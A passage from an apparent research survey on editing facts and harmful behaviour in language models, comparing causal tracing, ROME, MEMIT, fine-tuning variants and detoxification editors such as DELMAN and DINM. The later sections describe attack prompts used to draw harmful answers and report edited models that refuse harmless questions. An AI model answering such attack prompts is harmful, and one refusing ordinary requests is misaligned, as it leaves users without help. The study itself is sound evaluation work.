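Causal tracing can also give different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that GPT-2 XL completes with "Paris". The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. This is awkward for a developer, whose single edit has to work however users phrase the question. But these are only five prompts from a software demonstration, so they don't establish how often the peak moves. If the trace restores several layers together, a shift of four layers could also be imprecision in the method, though a shift of eight is harder to explain that way.

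Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model, provide mixed evidence on whether locating a fact shows where to edit it. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, instead of always predicting the next token. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found the strongest MLP effects in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, as in ordinary models. They then moved a four-layer editing window through each model and ranked the positions by edit success and by strength of trace. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with strong traces.

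The correlation for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared averages over two different sets of facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether a fact's own trace predicts how well an edit to that fact works. Average curves can match closely even if individual traces don't predict how well edits work. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so the correlation is based on fewer independent measurements than there are windows.

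Dream is the more informative case because it helps rule out the possibility that the mismatch arises simply because causal tracing identifies the wrong region. Park and Jo also located facts by measuring how sensitive the answer was to each MLP's output and, separately, by setting those outputs to zero. In Dream, both methods agreed with causal tracing at 0.98. All three found the same region, yet it was a poor guide to where edits would work. In DiffuGPT, another model they studied, the trace was strongest at the first token of the subject's name, but edits worked best at the last (91 percent efficacy against 62).

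Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing them on 500 held-out facts. The best windows were layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3, 4 to 7 in LLaDA and Dream, and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5. Testing can also find good locations in models that don't handle language. In *HypoLoop*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose locations in scientific prediction models by validating the edits themselves. On one task, this cut the error by 48 to 59 percent compared with fixed locations.

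### Whether a successful edit proves the location

When researchers edit a component that seems responsible for a behaviour and the behaviour changes, they often count this as proof that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case where that evidence looks very strong but is misleading.

They studied truthfulness, measured on 817 questions that people tend to answer with popular misconceptions. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. Following an earlier study, they trained a small classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and took the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers as the location of truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made answers more truthful, while doing the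 same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

The location seems well established, but a fixed vector is a crude edit, and its direction comes from the same data that selected the heads. So Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, using a form of preference tuning with a rank-one LoRA addition that could act only through the chosen heads. Editing the 16 located heads this way worked about as well as tuning all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient alone, although none of the five had an accurate classifier.

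The first comparison therefore measured how well a weak edit suited each set of heads. A fair test of a location needs the best available edit at that location and at others chosen at random. The located heads kept a slight advantage when the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch say those heads may have more to do with what the model knows than with what it writes, but they do not treat this as firm evidence.

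### Whether location can limit damage or explain a change

Tracing also doesn't identify where an edit would do the least harm to neighbouring facts. Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis with a score for unwanted changes to similar subjects and reached the same conclusion. This matters because a defender of localization can argue that targeted edits are attractive mainly because they limit side effects, so if an edit works almost anywhere, the developer should choose the place where it does the least harm.

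The reply is stronger if the location comes from another method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA additions to Llama 3.1 8B, either in all layers or in only an early, middle or late quarter of them. They taught the model five kinds of content, including new words, facts and rules of behaviour. They then tested whether the model learned each item, whether it could apply the item in new contexts, and whether it avoided applying it to similar prompts where it was not relevant. They call this last property boundedness.

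For new words, LoRA in the early layers learned almost as well as LoRA in all layers (97.2 percent against 99.7) and raised boundedness from 39.7 to 68.0 percent, but scores for applying the words to new contexts fell by 44 percentage points. For facts, LoRA in the late layers improved boundedness by 23.8 points over LoRA in all layers, but the share of facts learned fell from 89.6 to 52.1 percent. Some of that improvement may come from learning fewer facts, since a model can't apply a fact in the wrong place if it hasn't learned it.

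For rules of behaviour, by contrast, LoRA in all layers did best on every measure, including boundedness, at 89.6 percent. LoRA in only the middle layers came close, at 85.8 percent. With LoRA in only the late layers, the model learned the required action almost as well as with LoRA in all layers, but boundedness was 21.6 points lower than with the middle layers, so the model often took the action when it shouldn't have. The middle layers had this advantage over the late ones in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested.

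Location therefore affects how widely a change applies, but this study provides no evidence that tracing can find the right location, because the researchers divided the model by depth without tracing anything. Their LoRA additions learned facts better in late layers than in early ones, whereas ROME and MEMIT usually edit early-to-middle layers, so the best location seems to depend on the editing method and on what the developer wants to change. It also depends on the model, which accounted for more of the variation in their results than the kind of learning did. They did not test unrelated abilities or safety, and they say it is still unknown whether confining an update reduces collateral damage or only moves it.

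Localization might also make a change easier to explain. An auditor with the weights from before and after an edit can confirm that only one matrix differs, and a trace may help explain how the model produced the old answer. The first benefit comes from confining the edit to one matrix, regardless of how the developer chose it. Wang and Veitch give a reason for caution about monitoring. If many unrelated heads can control the same behaviour, an auditor who watches only the located ones could miss a later change elsewhere.

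### From facts to dispositions

The evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit is fairly strong for facts like those in CounterFact, but weaker for anything else. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models with at most six billion parameters, and they warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently.

Causal tracing is as hard to apply to a disposition as ROME is, because it also needs a subject, plus a particular answer to measure. For the insulting assistant, a researcher could add noise to one provocation and measure the probability of one insult. The result might not hold for the next provocation, because the trace moved so far when Benz and colleagues reworded a simple fact.

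Truthfulness is closer to a disposition, since it has to show in answers to many different questions, and Wang and Veitch found several locations where edits to it worked equally well. Their result covers one behaviour in one model, and they found the locations with classifiers rather than by tracing. The rules in Ramnauth and Scassellati's study were new and artificial, and teaching a model a new rule may differ from weakening a habit it learned from a huge amount of text.

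None of these experiments shows whether a model's tendency to insult people is located in a small part of it, or whether editing that part would do less collateral damage than editing elsewhere. DINM, an editing method for reducing harmful replies, searches for a "toxic layer" before it changes any weights. Even if its edits reduce abuse, that alone wouldn't show that the layer it found was the source. To find out, the developer would have to make equally well-optimized edits at other layers and compare the remaining abuse and the damage to the model's other behavior.

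## Factual corrections: specialised editors tested against fine-tuning

If a correction works at almost any layer, a developer may not need ROME's formula either, and could instead fine-tune a single layer with the right amount of training. Editing papers long reported that this works badly, which gave researchers a reason to build specialised editors. Since 2024, two groups have traced much of the failure to the fine-tuning methods used in those papers.

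### How fine-tuning became the weak baseline

Many editing papers represent fine-tuning by FT-L, the method Meng and colleagues compared with ROME, which trains a single layer and caps how much its weights can change. When editing one fact at a time, FT-L is competitive except on rewordings. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) lists CounterFact scores for both methods on GPT-2 XL beside its own results. FT-L reached 99.1 percent efficacy and scored 70.3 percent on neighbouring facts, against 75.4 percent for ROME. On rewordings, it scored 48.7 percent and ROME 96.4 percent.

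FT-L does far worse after a thousand edits in a row. Yang, Tang and colleagues re-examined these baselines in "Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing" and measured an efficacy of zero on Llama 3. They point out that FT-L trains the model on only the last token of the answer. If the right answer is "four grams a day", FT-L trains the model to write "day" but not "four". Their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference cite the papers that introduced AlphaEdit and RLEdit, another editor, as examples of work that reports poor results for fine-tuning.

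The label "FT-L" doesn't always refer to the same method. *DynEdit* (2026) describes it as LoRA training of the last layer or some other small set of weights. A reader who sees "FT-L" in a results table therefore can't tell from the name which method the new editor outperformed. A later variant, FT-M, trains on every token of the answer but not on the prompt, and is the version that matters in the tests below.

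### Better training data

Gangadhar and Stratos kept the ordinary training algorithm and changed the training data and what the loss covered. They trained a LoRA adapter for GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits together, computing the loss only on the new answer, not on the prompt. For each edit they added 15 copies with random text in front, so that the fact would not depend on one context. They also added 20 other statements, taken from the dataset's training portion, that the edits were not supposed to affect.

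The overall score was the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality, which is low if any of the three is low. Plain fine-tuning scored 52.8. Restricting the loss to the answer raised this to 54.3, adding the copies with random openings raised it to 63.7, and adding the other statements raised it to 86.5, compared with 85.8 for MEMIT. The last gain came from locality, which rose from 38.0 to 72.0 percent, close to MEMIT's 73.7. So the damage to neighbouring facts that had given fine-tuning a bad reputation was largely due to missing training examples.

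The same model wrote badly, though. Gangadhar and Stratos's measure of variety in its word sequences fell from 622 to 352 after the edits, a sign of repetitive text. CounterFact's usual scores don't measure this because they only compare the probabilities of two given answers. When the researchers added ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data, variety recovered to 609 and the combined score fell only slightly, to 84.8. They did not test general capability.

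Training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, without LoRA, raised the combined score to 91.1. These layers are among those MEMIT edits, but Gangadhar and Stratos report no other range, so it is unclear whether another range would work better. When they edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, ROME kept its lead over fine-tuning on CounterFact (89.2 to 83.1), but fine-tuning led on ZsRE (51.4 to 47.9). For single edits, they replaced the random statements with the 15 most similar ones, which worked better.

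### What counts as a right answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much lenient scoring inflates the results of editing. They built a benchmark, QAEdit, from three existing sets of trivia questions, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. Six editing methods corrected Llama 2's answers in 38.5 percent of cases on average, whereas the scoring that editing papers normally use gave success rates of about 96 percent.

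Part of the gap comes from teacher forcing, the shortcut that He and colleagues avoid. Suppose the patched assistant still answers "eight grams a day" instead of "four grams a day", and each word is one token. The tester marks "eight" wrong, then supplies "four" and asks for the next token. The model correctly predicts "grams", then "a" and "day", each time given the correct preceding words. It scores 75 percent, even though the answer it would give a user could poison them.

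In controlled tests on Llama 3, however, teacher forcing inflated scores less than cutting each answer off at the length of the correct one. With the bare question as the prompt and answers still cut off, ROME's score fell only from 98.5 to 96.7 percent when the model had to write the answer itself, and FT-M's stayed at 100. When the testers let the model write until it stopped, FT-M fell from 100 to 20.2 percent and ROME from 95.4 to 47.8. One edited model correctly named the first winner of the physics Nobel, then repeated the name over and over. Another answered "April 1st" and then added a false statement about April 2nd.

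The judge, another language model, also rejected right answers followed by irrelevant remarks, so some of these failures are milder than the scores suggest. But an answer that gives the right dose and then a wrong one is not a usable correction.

Realistic scoring also changes which method ranks first. These results are percentages for Llama 3 on QAEdit. GRACE and WISE are the editors that store corrections in a side memory.

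| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, free writing | 1,000 edits in a row, free writing | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

The usual scoring makes all five look nearly perfect. With free writing, ROME leads for a single edit and FT-M leads after a thousand, although by then FT-M has destroyed almost all the model's answers to unrelated questions. GRACE protects those answers perfectly and corrects almost nothing. (ROME here is a repaired version of the original code.)

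### Training on all the edits together

The same first author, Wanli Yang, then asked why fine-tuning deteriorates so badly over a thousand edits. Editing studies usually finish training on one fact before starting the next, which Yang, Tang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through all the facts repeatedly, in shuffled order, and each pass moves the weights a little towards all the answers.

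They changed only this order and still updated the weights after every example. On Llama 3 with 1,000 ZsRE edits, FT-M's efficacy rose from 75.3 to 99.7 percent and its generalization from 67.2 to 91.8 percent. On Mistral-7B, its efficacy rose from 41.1 to 100 percent. AdaLoRA rose from 3.8 to 90.5 percent on Llama 3. FT-L stayed at zero, as expected for a method that trains on a single token.

To see what went wrong in depth-first training, the researchers divided the 1,000 edits into five groups and trained on each group in turn. By the end, the model still gave the new answer for 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, every group ended at 97 percent or higher.

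Breadth-first training raised FT-M's general capability score on Llama 3 from 28.3 to 39.3, still far below the unedited model's 57.3, and on Mistral the score fell slightly. The researchers also made each training step less erratic by averaging the gradient over a small group of examples, a mini-batch, instead of updating the weights after each example. Larger batches raised FT-M's capability score substantially but slightly reduced generalization.

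### The sweep over 160 locations

Yang, Tang and colleagues also tested where to fine-tune. In each of Llama 3's 32 layers, they tried five choices: the entire layer, all of the attention part, all of the MLP, or one of two matrices within the MLP. They trained each of the 160 locations separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits, and did the same for Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

Efficacy was almost perfect at nearly every location. This supports Hase and colleagues' evidence that facts can be changed at many layers, and extends it to attention, which ROME does not edit. Edits generalized best to rewordings after training in early layers, around 3 to 8, and after training larger parts of a layer. General capability was best preserved after training a single MLP matrix, especially in later layers. The researchers put capability first, reasoning that extra training data can repair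 generalization. They chose the MLP's final matrix in layer 22 for Llama 3, the same matrix in layer 6 for Qwen, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral.

They named the resulting method LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with breadth-first training. It is ordinary fine-tuning of one place in the model.

### The comparison at 3,000 edits

The main experiment applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets and scored them on text the model generated freely. Every method trained on answers that ended with a stop token, which removes the fault that had greatly lowered FT-M's scores in "The Mirage of Model Editing". The competing methods included RLEdit, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, and UltraEdit, which computes them with lightweight linear algebra. Each cell gives efficacy, generalization and general capability on ZsRE.

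| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – / – / 57.26 | – / – / 44.82 | – / – / 58.52 |
| MEMIT | 26.23 / 23.30 / 25.67 | 24.30 / 19.60 / 18.11 | 39.57 / 32.10 / 47.87 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50 / 40.57 / 54.71 | 3.30 / 3.00 / 15.13 | 2.70 / 2.33 / 16.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.67 / 59.40 / 57.41 | 26.10 / 19.53 / 21.30 | 54.57 / 47.60 / 60.74 |
| UltraEdit | 34.93 / 22.67 / 55.93 | 40.43 / 23.40 / 44.22 | 40.10 / 19.77 / 59.25 |
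| LocFT-BF | 98.97 / 75.83 / 57.04 | 98.93 / 49.57 / 42.73 | 98.87 / 74.37 / 59.07 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average lead of 33.7 points over the runner-up. On Llama 3, it took 0.27 seconds per edit, while AlphaEdit took 12.3 seconds.

Confining the training to one place helped preserve capability in two of the models. Full fine-tuning on the same ZsRE edits reached similar efficacy and better generalization, but cut capability to 40.4 on Llama 3 and 16.1 on Mistral. It did not harm Qwen on this dataset.

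The researchers then applied 100,000 ZsRE edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights. Efficacy was 99.8 percent and generalization 57.6 percent, while capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Searching for the best location would have taken too much compute at that size, so they based their choice of layer on the small model's, using either the same layer number or the same relative depth. Both rules worked in tests with 1,000 edits.

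### How far the result holds

LocFT-BF has an advantage over AlphaEdit because the developer fine-tunes again on all earlier edits whenever a new one arrives, while AlphaEdit applies each batch only once. Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and a vendor would surely keep a list of its own corrections. Retraining is also fast at this scale, taking under 15 minutes for 3,000 edits at 0.27 seconds each. But each retraining changes the weights in a new way, so the developer has to test all the old fixes again along with the new one.

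Access to the whole list can't explain the entire gap, because MEMIT can also take many edits at once. When Yang, Sun and colleagues gave it 1,000 QAEdit questions in a single batch on Llama 3, it did better than with smaller batches but still corrected fewer than 30 percent.

LocFT-BF also benefits from how its location was chosen. The researchers picked each model's location using ZsRE, one of the three test datasets, and three of the five benchmarks in the final capability score. The competing methods kept their official settings apart from a tuned batch size, so AlphaEdit's collapse on Mistral may partly reflect settings that don't suit that model. The choice of location probably had little effect on the efficacy figures, since almost every location scored near 100 percent, but it may have affected the capability figures more. Reassuringly, when the researchers used the general rule to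 set the location for a different kind of model and tested it on a new dataset, LocFT-BF reached 96.3 percent efficacy and its capability score fell by 1.5 points.

A more serious gap is that the main results don't measure locality. Yang, Tang and colleagues measured general capability instead, which they consider a more rigorous test of whether an edit disturbs other knowledge. But broad exams can miss damage to neighbouring facts, where fine-tuning has performed worst. Gangadhar and Stratos had to add extra statements to the training data to protect those facts, whereas the standard LocFT-BF trains on only one question and answer per fact. It may still protect neighbouring facts well because it changes so little of the model, but these results don't show whether it does.

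Locality is hard to score. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that, on about half of CounterFact's locality prompts, an unedited Llama 3 scored 97.6 by one measure of accuracy and 35.7 by another. This is a reason to report locality with its definition and to compare it with the unedited model's score.

LocFT-BF's generalization was also uneven. On CounterFact, it scored 33.2 percent with Llama 3, behind MEMIT's 48.5 and AlphaEdit's 39.9, and only 11.8 percent with Qwen. CounterFact creates many of its rewordings by putting irrelevant text before the original prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use random openings in training. When the researchers added five random openings per edit to LocFT-BF's training, its score rose to 50.9 percent on Llama 3 and 44.9 percent on Qwen, ahead of both other methods. Its lead over MEMIT on Llama 3 was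 small, but MEMIT's edits had reduced the model's capability score from 57.3 to 19.3.

Implementation matters about as much. When the same researchers ran LocFT-BF in a standard fine-tuning library, without the random openings, generalization on CounterFact with Llama 3 rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent. They attribute such differences to low-level details such as how each program averages the loss. A gap of ten or twenty points in generalization between two editors may therefore come from the software.

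### Newer editors and the corrected baseline

EngramEdit, an editor from Cai and colleagues, changes only a table of vectors for short runs of tokens. They tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in the table. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, EngramEdit had 99.5 percent efficacy, 97.0 percent generalization and 85.2 percent locality, compared with 86.8 percent locality for the unedited model. Their fine-tuning baseline had 94.9 percent efficacy, 63.6 percent generalization and 43.8 percent locality.

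That baseline improves on depth-first training but differs from LocFT-BF, which the paper leaves out. The baseline makes up to 25 passes over each batch of 100 edits and never returns to it, so the last batch can still overwrite the first. It also updates the weights after every example. Cai and colleagues score ZsRE answers with teacher forcing, two years after Gangadhar and Stratos's paper and well after "The Mirage of Model Editing" had explained the problem with that method.

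In a more revealing comparison, they fine-tuned the same table directly, changing only the entries that the model looks up at the end of the subject's name. With the original prompts alone, direct fine-tuning reached 59.1 percent generalization on CounterFact. With the same four generated rewordings per fact as EngramEdit, it reached 90.7 percent, and its efficacy and locality almost equalled EngramEdit's. Most of EngramEdit's lead on CounterFact therefore came from the rewordings. On ZsRE, EngramEdit stayed ahead even when both methods used the rewordings, with 97.3 percent efficacy and 93.7 percent generalization, against 67.2 and 64.2 percent for direct fine-tuning. EngramEdit's joint calculation seems to help there, unless breadth-first training over all 2,000 edits would close the gap.

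Cai and colleagues report side effects in unusual detail. Accuracy on ZsRE's unrelated questions fell only from 41.6 to 38.3 percent, but the edited model got about one in eight of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Questions that combine several facts remained hard. Even when the edited model could reason in steps, it correctly answered 36.9 percent of two-step questions and 15.1 percent of four-step ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, the next best method on two-step questions, reached 12.6 percent.

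Unlike ROME and fine-tuning, EngramEdit stores its changes as separate vectors for exact sequences of tokens, so a developer can switch off only the changes for one fact, fewer than five on average. Switching them off reversed 5,228 of 5,850 successful answers, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes reversed none. However, the method only works on models that have a table of such vectors.

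Other recent papers vary widely in what they call fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), it means training a new LoRA addition for each edit and merging it into the model before starting the next, which is depth-first training again. In *EvoEdit* (2025), it means training all the weights, the version that badly damaged Llama 3 and Mistral. *ALOE* (2026) compares its method with five specialised editors and no fine-tuning at all. *AnyEdit++* (2026) takes a fine-tuning editor called FT-UKE as a starting point for long answers and describes it as already strong. These few papers can't show how widely researchers have adopted the corrected baseline, but a claim that a new editor "beats fine-tuning" still needs checking against the paper's appendix.

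Fine-tuning's advantage may not carry over to every kind of model. Park and Jo compared constrained fine-tuning with their version of MEMIT on LLaDA, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. On one dataset, both methods had 60 percent efficacy. MEMIT generalized better, with edits that held on 36 percent of rewordings against 21 percent for fine-tuning, but its locality was lower (12 percent against 18). Their improved version of MEMIT reached 87 percent efficacy and 52 percent generalization.

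### One urgent correction

A developer who has to fix the painkiller's dose today needs only one edit. There are no earlier edits to overwrite, so the order of training hardly matters, and AlphaEdit's collapse after 3,000 edits on Mistral is no reason to reject it for a first edit. The large benchmarks are more useful to a vendor that expects to make many corrections over the years, and that vendor has a strong case for fine-tuning on the full list of accumulated corrections.

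The evidence is closer for single edits. In the free-writing tests by Yang, Sun and colleagues, ROME beat FT-M on ZsRE by 11 to 18 points in all three models, but on CounterFact it did better in one model and worse in two. FT-M had no stop token or extra training data in those tests, so a well-prepared fine-tuning run would probably do better. Gangadhar and Stratos supplied extra data, and their single-edit results were split between the two datasets. The missing experiment would test one correction at a time and combine several wordings, related facts to preserve, a stop token, and answers that the model writes freely.

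Averages over thousands of edits also don't show whether a particular edit worked. An efficacy of 98.97 percent means that about 31 of 3,000 corrections failed, and the developer needs to check whether the painkiller is among them, which is easy to do. The generalization figure of 75.83 percent is more worrying, because it means that roughly one reworded question in four still gets a wrong answer. A benchmark counts each wrong answer equally, whether the question is about a footballer's position or a lethal dose. Yang, Tang and colleagues did test 930 medical edits, where LocFT-BF reached about 98 percent efficacy on each of three models, but that benchmark has no reworded questions.

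A developer with one fact to fix can make up for some of this by hand. In an afternoon, they can write fifty ways of asking about the dose, including some that use brand names or ask how many tablets to take, and collect the correct doses of the most similar drugs. They can then fine-tune on all of it directly. With ROME, they could add the other drugs' keys to the matrix C and give them extra weight, which would help preserve the model's current answers about those drugs, including any wrong ones. The developer needs a second set of rewordings and similar drugs for testing, because scores on the set used for training would show little about how the model answers other questions.

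None of these benchmarks can guide the repair of the assistant that insults people, since every item in them has one short right answer.

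## Harmful replies: targeted edits tested against safety training

Fact editors such as ROME and MEMIT are poorly suited to fixing the insulting assistant, because provocations share no subject and thousands of different civil replies would be acceptable. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) both left the two methods out of their tests on harmful replies for lack of a subject.

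A developer can still use the mathematics of fact editing if a particular word signals the flaw. In *DELMAN*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 pick out the word or phrase in each of 200 harmful requests that was likely to trigger a harmful answer. They averaged each word's key over five sentences, computed a value that made the model give one fixed refusal, and inserted all the key-value pairs with MEMIT's formula. They also penalized drift to keep the model's answers to "What is [word]?" close to the old ones.

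On Vicuna-7B, the edit cut the success rate of attacks from 82.1 to 6.7 percent while leaving the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, at about 6.8. LoRA training on the same requests, each paired with a safe reply, only cut the success rate to 23.2 percent and lowered MT-Bench to 5.6. On Llama 2, the edit again stopped more attacks, but it lowered MT-Bench from 6.9 to 6.3, while LoRA left it unchanged. The LoRA training was also only one pass over 200 examples, which is very little safety training. Requests for help with a crime often contain a telltale word, but a provocation that draws an insult may not.

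Harmful replies can be abusive, as with the insulting assistant, or can help with a request that the model should refuse. Most of the research on editing concerns the second kind.

### How DINM chooses and tunes a layer

Wang and colleagues designed DINM to work without a subject. It needs one example, made up of a harmful question inside an attack prompt, an unsafe reply and a safe reply. An attack prompt is wording placed around a question to make a model more likely to answer it.

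1. The developer runs the model on the safe reply and on the unsafe one, and records the internal vectors after every layer.
2. The developer measures the distance between the two at each layer and picks the layer where it is largest. Wang and colleagues call this the toxic layer.
3. In that layer, the developer lets only the second MLP matrix change, the same matrix that ROME edits.
4. The developer tunes this matrix for ten steps of gradient descent.

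The loss has two parts:

```
loss = 0.1 × [−log P(safe reply | attack)]  +  KL(new model, old model) on a harmless request
```

The first part makes the safe reply more probable, and the second penalizes changes to the model's answer to one ordinary request. The developer also ends every user's message with a sentence asking the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

DINM is therefore constrained fine-tuning of one matrix, combined with a prompt. Its main novelty is its search for a layer to edit, which is crude. On Mistral-7B it chose the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test attacks. On Llama 2 it chose layer 29 for 1,147 of them and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. Every layer adds to the vector, so distances tend to grow with depth. The search doesn't correct for this, so it may be detecting depth more than toxicity.

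Wang and colleagues defend the search by comparing it with editing a randomly selected layer. On Mistral, the share of safe replies fell from 96.6 percent with the last layer, which the search chose, to 67.9 percent with the random one. The lower figure comes from layer 1, though, and editing layers 15 and 31 gave 76.7 and 77.6 percent. The last layer was still clearly the best of the four, but the paper lists only one learning rate for Mistral, which may not have suited the other layers. Wang and Veitch found the same weakness in earlier evidence for localization.

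The added sentence, without any change to the weights, raised Mistral's share of safe replies from about 46 to 71.6 percent, half of DINM's total gain.

### The SafeEdit comparison

To test DINM, Wang and colleagues built the SafeEdit benchmark. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, including offensive language, bias, crime and privacy, and the researchers combined them with 48 attack prompts. A classifier with about 97 percent accuracy labels each reply as safe or unsafe.

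Defence success is SafeEdit's version of efficacy, the share of safe replies to the attack used for the edit. Defence generalization is the share of safe replies to four variations on that attack: the question alone, the same question in another attack prompt, another question in the same attack prompt, and a new question in a new attack prompt. SafeEdit also tests the model on trivia and summarization, and scores its fluency by the variety in its word sequences.

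DINM raised defence generalization from 43.5 to 86.7 percent on Llama 2 and from 47.3 to 96.8 percent on Mistral. The next best methods were the fine-tuning editor FT-L on Llama 2, with 74.0 percent, and MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, on Mistral, with 66.1 percent. DINM lowered trivia accuracy by 1.8 points on Llama 2 and 3.7 on Mistral.

Wang and colleagues then compared DINM with two kinds of safety training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on a separate set of attacks. Both training methods used the 4,050 attacks in SafeEdit's training data, whereas DINM used one attack. "Safe replies" below is the average for questions alone and for new questions in new attack prompts.

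| Method | Llama 2: safe replies (%) | Llama 2: trivia (%) | Llama 2: fluency | Mistral: safe replies (%) | Mistral: trivia (%) | Mistral: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 65.9 | 55.2 | 6.16 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 5.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.6 | 3.27 | 87.5 | 10.3 | 4.89 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 50.1 | 3.59 | 93.7 | 6.1 | 5.38 |
| DINM | 92.2 | 51.6 | 6.16 | 97.1 | 42.9 | 4.34 |

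DINM produced the most safe replies on both models, but its lead on Llama 2 is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists three edits of that model, each made with a different example, which scored 84.3, 87.5 and 92.8 percent. Their average is 88.2, not 92.2, and the lowest score only equals DPO's.

The collapse in Mistral's trivia scores after safety training seems to reflect a poor training recipe more than a limit of the method. Wang and colleagues describe training data made up of attacks, which teaches a model to refuse but gives it no practice in answering. A developer would normally mix in ordinary requests. Fine-tuning on facts had a similar problem until Gangadhar and Stratos added examples of what should stay the same. DINM does include one harmless request in its loss, but removing it lowered Mistral's trivia score only from 47.5 to 46.1 percent.

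Wang and colleagues also found that an edit on one category of harm carried over to the others. In every category, more than 70 percent of replies were safe on Llama 2, and more than 95 percent on Mistral. They suggest that different kinds of harmful request activate the same region of the model. A simpler explanation is that the edited model refuses far more often, whatever the request. They saw this when they asked edited models which city is home to the International Criminal Court, and the models usually apologized and said they had no opinions or biases.

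### The claim that DINM erases toxicity

According to Wang and colleagues, DINM partly erases toxic regions of the model, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave them in place and bypass them. The researchers trained a classifier on Mistral's final vectors to recognize toxic comments, then measured how closely the columns of the chosen matrix pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. DINM reduced this similarity by 2.72 percent. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO hardly changed it, but they did change the matrix's input vectors, which DINM left unchanged.

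Much of this contrast follows from how the methods work. DINM freezes every layer below the matrix, so a given prompt still sends it the same vectors, and any effect of the edit has to come from the matrix itself. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO can spread their changes over the whole model, so this matrix doesn't have to change much.

A reduction of 2.72 percent also leaves nearly all of the measured toxicity in place. Wang and colleagues call their account of the mechanism hypothetical, and they didn't test whether someone could recover the harmful replies from the edited model.

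The other half of the claim, that DPO works by avoiding toxic parts of the model, is doubtful too. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this by setting the 256 most toxic MLP neurons to their post-DPO activations and leaving the rest of the model as it was before DPO. Depending on the model, this reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the contrast between suppression and permanent change, and says the DINM analysis "demonstrates" it.

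### Replies to harmless requests

Trivia questions and summarization tasks may be poor tests of whether an edited assistant still helps people. Lu and colleagues added a more direct test. They compared the model's replies to harmless requests before and after the edit and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. They also measured fluency on safe requests instead of attacks. These are their results for Llama 3.

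| Method | Defence generalization (%) | Similarity on harmless requests (out of 100) | Fluency | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.0 | – | 7.89 | 64.8 |
| FT-L | 90.6 | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0 |
| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7 |

DINM has the best defence in the table and a normal trivia score, but its replies to harmless requests barely resemble the original model's. An assistant patched this way would be useless, and the original SafeEdit scores for trivia and summaries would not show it. The damage varied by model, and on a Mistral chat model DINM's similarity score was 66.2.

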